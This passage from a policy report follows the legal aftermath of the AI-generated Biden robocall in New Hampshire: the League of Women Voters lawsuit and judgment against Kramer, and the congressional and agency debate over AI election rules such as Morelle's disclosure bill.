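The FCC has much more leverage over Lingo than over Kramer. In the settlement, Lingo agreed that the $1 million was a debt to the government and that it would owe interest if it missed a payment. Lingo also had a business to protect, and in February 2024 the FCC had told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it failed to deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours.

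### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

The League's New Hampshire and national organisations and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo and Life Corp. in March 2024, and added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant that May. Two of their four claims were under New Hampshire laws that require recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and forbid callers to misrepresent where a political call comes from. A third, under the TCPA, was over the use of an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent.

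The fourth and most ambitious claim relied on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting or trying to vote. The League argued that the Biden message made an implicit threat by suggesting that people who voted on Tuesday would lose their vote in November. Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting asked the court to dismiss the case, but it refused in March 2025, holding that the message could plausibly count as attempted intimidation or coercion.

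None of the companies went to trial. The plaintiffs permanently dropped their claims against Lingo that month, with neither side paying the other's costs, according to the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025). Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting accepted a consent judgment, a settlement issued as a court order. The court approved it on 29 May 2025, according to *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025), a statement from Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs.

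Kramer never responded, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations against him as true. In October 2025, Saint-Marc recommended judgment against him on all four claims. She found him liable under the TCPA for the calls that companies placed on his behalf. She calculated $500 for each voter under the TCPA and $2,000 under the two state laws, then tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. She based that finding largely on the FCC's order, which he had also not contested. Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted her recommendations in November, according to The Center Square.

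The court also barred Kramer nationwide from spoofing caller ID on election calls, sending recorded political messages without identifying who is behind them, or running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate or coerce voters. The order addresses deepfakes directly by barring him from using an automatic dialing system for election calls with a recording altered to misrepresent what someone said, unless that person has consented. Saint-Marc rejected the plaintiffs' broader request for an order telling Kramer to obey the relevant laws, because an injunction must specify what it forbids.

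The judgment is a weak precedent for using the Voting Rights Act against deepfakes. Courts disagree about whether private groups can sue under this part of the Act, and Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that they could. Lingo had raised the question, but the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo before the court ruled.

Kramer told the Associated Press by email that he had not responded to the lawsuit because he "was already acquitted on 22 counts". But the court entered a default against him on 29 August 2024, more than nine months before the verdict, and Saint-Marc noted his apparent efforts to avoid being served with the court papers. Kramer called the case a publicity stunt and said he would not pay the $22,500. He will find it harder to keep refusing this payment than the FCC's, because this is a court judgment and binds him now. If he breaks the injunction, the court can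 hold him in contempt.

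## How committee members used the call in the debate over AI election rules

Both leaders of the Committee on House Administration cited the New Hampshire robocall within ten days, but only Morelle used it to argue for action on elections. He asked for a federal investigation, supported new rules at two agencies and introduced a bill to make political advertisers disclose their use of AI. The committee, under Steil, never advanced that bill.

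### Morelle's letter to the Attorney General

On Monday 22 January 2024, the day after the call, Morelle (2024) wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland and asked the Justice Department to investigate immediately. Kramer's name was not yet public, and Morelle blamed "a party or parties unknown". He wanted "a forceful response from federal officials" to deter others. He also offered to work with the department on "meaningful and well-defined standards" if Congress could help law enforcement detect and prevent such attempts, but did not say what those standards should be.

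The Justice Department does not appear to have charged anyone over the call or announced an investigation. Its one known step came six months later, on 25 July 2024, when it filed a statement of interest in the League of Women Voters' lawsuit, according to its *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2024). Such a statement gives the government's view in a case it is not part of. The companies that carried the call had argued that robocalls do not violate the part of the Voting Rights Act the League relied on, Newsday reported. The department defended the right of private parties to sue under that provision. Jane Young, the U.S. attorney for New Hampshire, said robocalls can violate voting rights by deceiving or frightening voters, according to the Justice Department. Morelle had sent her office a copy of his January letter.

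### The hearing of 30 January 2024

The committee's hearing on 30 January covered Congress's own use of AI, not elections. Witnesses came from the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office, the Government Accountability Office and the office that runs the House's administrative services. They described uses such as summarising legislation, drafting memos and helping visually impaired library patrons.

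Steil mentioned the call in one sentence. After saying that new technology brings "risks and rewards", he noted that someone had used AI "to mimic President Biden's voice in a recent election robocall". He then turned to the benefits for research and government paperwork, according to the House Administration Committee Republicans. He did not mention that the message told people not to vote. He treated the call as a reason for Congress to plan carefully for its own use of AI.

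Morelle praised the same uses of AI at greater length. But he also described the call as an attempt to "confuse and disenfranchise New Hampshire voters" and told the committee about his letter to Garland, according to the House Administration Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Morelle Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI* (2024). He then discussed deepfake pornography, which he had a bill to criminalise. Neither leader proposed an election rule in his opening remarks. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes*, they are the only members reported to have brought up the call.

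### Morelle turns to the agencies

When the FCC published its ruling on AI voices on 8 February, Morelle said he was pleased to see action "just weeks after New Hampshire voters were targeted". His office titled the statement *Ranking Member Morelle on FCC Decision to Outlaw AI-Robocalls* (House Administration Committee Democrats, 2024), which exaggerates the ruling in the same way as the FCC's own press release.

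Morelle introduced the first version of his disclosure bill on 7 June 2024. As leader of the committee's minority, he could not put the bill on its agenda, so in September he called a meeting of his own. On the 11th he invited Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and Spencer Overton, a law professor, to discuss AI and elections. According to RBR's *A Congressional Chat On AI To Include FEC, FCC Leaders*, his notice began with the New Hampshire call and followed with a newer example, an AI imitation of Martin Luther King Jr. endorsing a Republican candidate for Congress in Michigan.

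Steil had scheduled a hearing for the same day, where Republicans planned to ask six secretaries of state whether they were ready for the election. AI was among Morelle's priorities that autumn, but Steil did not include it among the priorities he described in Roll Call's *Election oversight continues to dominate, divide House Administration panel*. He talked about online donations and a Biden order on voting access that he suspected of helping Democrats.

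### A ban on false voting information

Kramer's message misled people about voting, impersonated a candidate, and did not disclose that the voice was AI-generated. Lawmakers have since tried to address these three problems separately.

A ban on false voting information would address the harm that Morelle emphasised most. U.S. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed one for AI-generated material in the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), which would prohibit distributing false AI-generated election media. His office's *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026) gives the Biden impersonation as an example of the threat.

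A ban like this would probably have covered Kramer, though he could have argued that his script only hinted at the falsehood. Limiting the ban to AI is harder to justify, because an impressionist reading the same script would have misled voters just as badly.

### A ban on impersonating candidates

Federal law already forbids a narrow kind of impersonation. Candidates for federal office and their employees or agents may not fraudulently claim to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. On 19 September 2024, the FEC confirmed in an interpretation that this rule applies when someone uses AI. Two Democratic and two Republican commissioners had put their names to a draft, according to the FEC's (2024) agenda. The commission also voted three to one, with two abstentions, not to write a new rule on deepfakes, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking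 in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024).

The interpretation would have made little difference in New Hampshire. Telling Biden's supporters not to write in his name was plainly damaging to him, but Kramer was not a candidate. He had worked for one, Dean Phillips, and a prosecutor might have argued that he was Phillips's agent, but that would have been difficult without evidence that the campaign directed the call.

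The AI Ads Act would remove the difficulty. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced it in July 2026, and the U.S. House's *AI Ads Act* (2026) is H.R. 9985. The bill adds a reference to AI, but the FEC has already said the existing rule covers AI. More importantly, the U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) deletes the words limiting the rule to candidates and their staff. It also drops the requirement that the deception be damaging. Anyone who fraudulently claimed to speak for a candidate would break the law, so the bill would have covered Kramer even if he had hired an impressionist instead of using AI.

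Another bill, H.R. 5272, would let the impersonated candidate sue. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Committee on House Administration. Derek Kilmer, formerly the top Democrat on the committee's modernization subcommittee, had put forward an earlier version. A federal candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution of deceptive AI-generated audio or video and claim damages, according to Legisletter's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). Biden was running for president, so he could have sued under the bill even though his name was not on the New Hampshire ballot. But the calls went out in about an hour, too quickly for a judge to stop them, so Biden could only have sought damages from a man who is already refusing to pay a court judgment.

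### Morelle's disclosure bill

Morelle chose a disclosure rule, which allows political messages made with AI but requires them to carry a statement that AI was used. His first version, H.R. 8668, died in the Committee on House Administration, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. He tried again on 23 July 2026 with H.R. 9922, the U.S. House's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026). All of its sponsors are Democrats.

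The terms closely follow those of a 2024 Senate bill, whose full text is in AGORA's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024). PRIA's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the new House bill, shows that the main provisions carried over. The bill covers political messages sent by broadcast, print, mail, internet or telephone bank. A message can qualify by referring to a candidate between 120 days before a primary and the general election. Under the Senate text, using a candidate's voice counts as referring to that candidate.

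The New Hampshire call fits this description closely. The bill would have required Kramer to disclose the use of AI because he paid for the call, but it would have required nothing of Carpenter or Lingo. For audio, the payer must include a spoken statement of at least four seconds at the beginning or end, naming the payer and saying that the payer "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents". A listener who heard the statement would have known that Biden had not recorded the message, but if it came at the end, anyone who hung up early would have missed it.

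The FEC could fine a violator up to $50,000 for each covered communication. The bill doesn't specify whether a robocall sent to thousands of people is one communication or thousands. It lists a telephone bank alongside newspapers and broadcasting stations as a channel for a communication, which suggests that the robocall counts once. On that reading, Kramer's maximum fine would have been $50,000, less than 1% of the FCC's $6 million fine. If each call counted separately, the maximum would have been $50,000 per call.

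The Senate text also treats anyone who fails to answer the FEC in time as admitting the facts alleged in the complaint. That provision would have suited this case well, because Kramer answered neither the FCC's charges nor the League's lawsuit.

### The FCC's proposal for broadcast ads

In July 2024 the FCC proposed that radio and television stations disclose when a political ad contains AI-generated content. The proposal covered ads for federal and state candidates and ads about political issues. Morelle expressed "strong support" for the proposal in a letter of 16 September, which the House Administration Committee Democrats (2024) published.

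The proposal Morelle supported would not have covered either example in his meeting notice. The New Hampshire message was a phone call, and the fake King endorsement appeared on TikTok, according to CyberScoop's *House Dem urges FCC to press ahead with disclosure rule around AI*. Morelle cited only the King example in his letter. He argued that television deserved attention first because it received most political ad spending. That is a reasonable case for the rule, but it doesn't depend on what happened in New Hampshire.

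The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Brendan Carr, who opposed it as a commissioner, now chairs the agency.

### Whether any of these rules would have stopped Kramer

A disclosure rule works best on people who intend to obey it. Kramer ignored the existing rule that he identify himself, so he probably would not have disclosed his use of AI either. The disclosure rule would have given regulators a simple charge to bring afterward, since they would need to show only that he had paid for an AI-generated message without the required statement. But the bill would not have helped them find him, as the tracebacks and Carpenter's decision to talk to reporters did.

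A clear federal ban on such calls might have deterred Kramer more than it would deter most people who hide their identity. He testified that he was confident he had broken no law, and he says he always meant to come forward. If both claims are true, the ban would have given him a good reason not to make the call. But his reported remark that the call was untraceable suggests he expected to stay hidden, in which case a ban would have worried him less.

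### The case against new federal rules

Steil does not appear to have argued publicly against AI election rules. He focused on other issues, including fraud in online donations. Speaking about that fraud at a committee meeting in May 2026, he said that campaign finance laws "were not written for the digital age", according to the House Administration Committee's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup*. Morelle could have made the same point in support of his own bill. Other Republicans argued against new rules in more detail, mostly in response to the FCC's broadcast proposal.

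Their most persistent objection was that the FCC was the wrong agency. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, told Rosenworcel that her plan would intrude on his agency's authority and could create "irreconcilable conflicts" between the two agencies' rules. Representatives Kat Cammack of Florida and Jay Obernolte of California cited his claim that the FEC alone had authority over political disclaimers, Communications Daily (2024) reported. Obernolte had been a guest at the committee's January hearing. Senator Mike Lee of Utah circulated a bill to block the FCC, and a House version followed in October, according to Congress Docket's *Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act* (2024).

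Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee replied that the FCC had required disclosures in political advertising for 80 years, Radio Ink reported. Weintraub said that no single agency could deal with the whole problem and that the two sets of rules could complement each other.

The Republican argument became a weaker reason for doing nothing when the FEC declined to act. Most FEC members seemed to believe they lacked the legal authority to write broader AI rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. If the FCC has no authority and the FEC has too little, only Congress can grant it. Morelle's bill would do so by ordering the FEC to write the rules, so the objection to the FCC doesn't apply.

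Sen. Lee's office also pointed out that the FCC's rule would oddly require a disclosure when an ad ran on television but not when the same ad ran on social media. Rosenworcel hoped that viewers who grew used to disclosures on television would become suspicious of online ads without them. But they might equally conclude that an online ad without a disclosure was genuine. Morelle's bill avoids this problem because it covers both television and online ads.

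Critics of the FCC's AI rulemaking repeatedly objected to its timing. In Axios' *Lee bill would ban FCC from AI rulemaking* (2024), Lee's spokesman said Lee supported "transparency in the use of AI in campaign ads" but objected to "a Democrat-run federal agency" changing the rules months before an election. Carr (2024) called the attempt "as misguided as it is unlawful". The complaint about timing was fair in the summer of 2024, but it is a weak objection to a bill that Congress could pass in 2027.

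The free speech objection holds up better. Cooksey (2024) urged agencies to be careful in "the constitutionally sensitive area of political speech". Morelle replied in his letter to the FCC by quoting the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision on the value of voters being "fully informed about the person or group who is speaking". That supports the part of his bill that requires whoever pays for an ad to give a name. It gives less support to the AI disclosure, which tells voters how the ad was made rather than who is speaking.

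Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) describes a "satirical" 2026 ad in Kentucky that used AI-generated video to show Representative Thomas Massie on a date with two Democratic congresswomen. Morelle's bill, which exempts only minor edits, would allow the ad if it carried a spoken notice and a written one on screen throughout. The notices would harm some satire, but far less than a ban that left a judge to decide whether the video was deceptive.

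Opponents also argue that existing law is enough. Torchinsky and Roberts, writing for the American Association of Political Consultants, said that statutes already regulate the fraudulent use of AI. The law firm Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) lists laws on wire fraud, voter suppression and "paid for by" notices among the available tools. Craig Holman of Public Citizen said that about 30 states have also passed laws against deceptive AI in their own elections, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

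The New Hampshire call supports this view up to a point, since regulators and a court found Kramer liable under laws that existed before he made it. But much of that liability depended on his using the telephone. If he had posted the recording online, he would not have falsified a caller ID or broken a consent rule. Morelle's argument for new rules is therefore strongest for the ads and videos that telephone law doesn't cover, and the King video illustrates it better than the call, which he cited more often.

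### After the 2026 elections

In May 2026 Morelle told Axios that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority for him if Democrats won the House. In October, senior Democrats working on intelligence and election oversight sent a letter asking social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information and deceptive AI content, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is unclear whether Morelle signed the letter.

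CBS News' *Democrats, retaking House majority, aim to derail Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that Democrats won the House on 3 November. They will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). *Morelle re-elected. Here's what could await in the next Congress* (Sharp, 2026) reported that voters re-elected Morelle and that he could take on a larger national role on elections. He is the obvious candidate to chair the committee because he is its senior Democrat, but his party does not appear to have confirmed him yet.

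H.R. 9922 will expire with the current Congress, so Morelle will have to introduce his bill a third time. As chairman he could schedule a committee vote on it, which he has never been able to do. The bill would still need to pass both chambers and get either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
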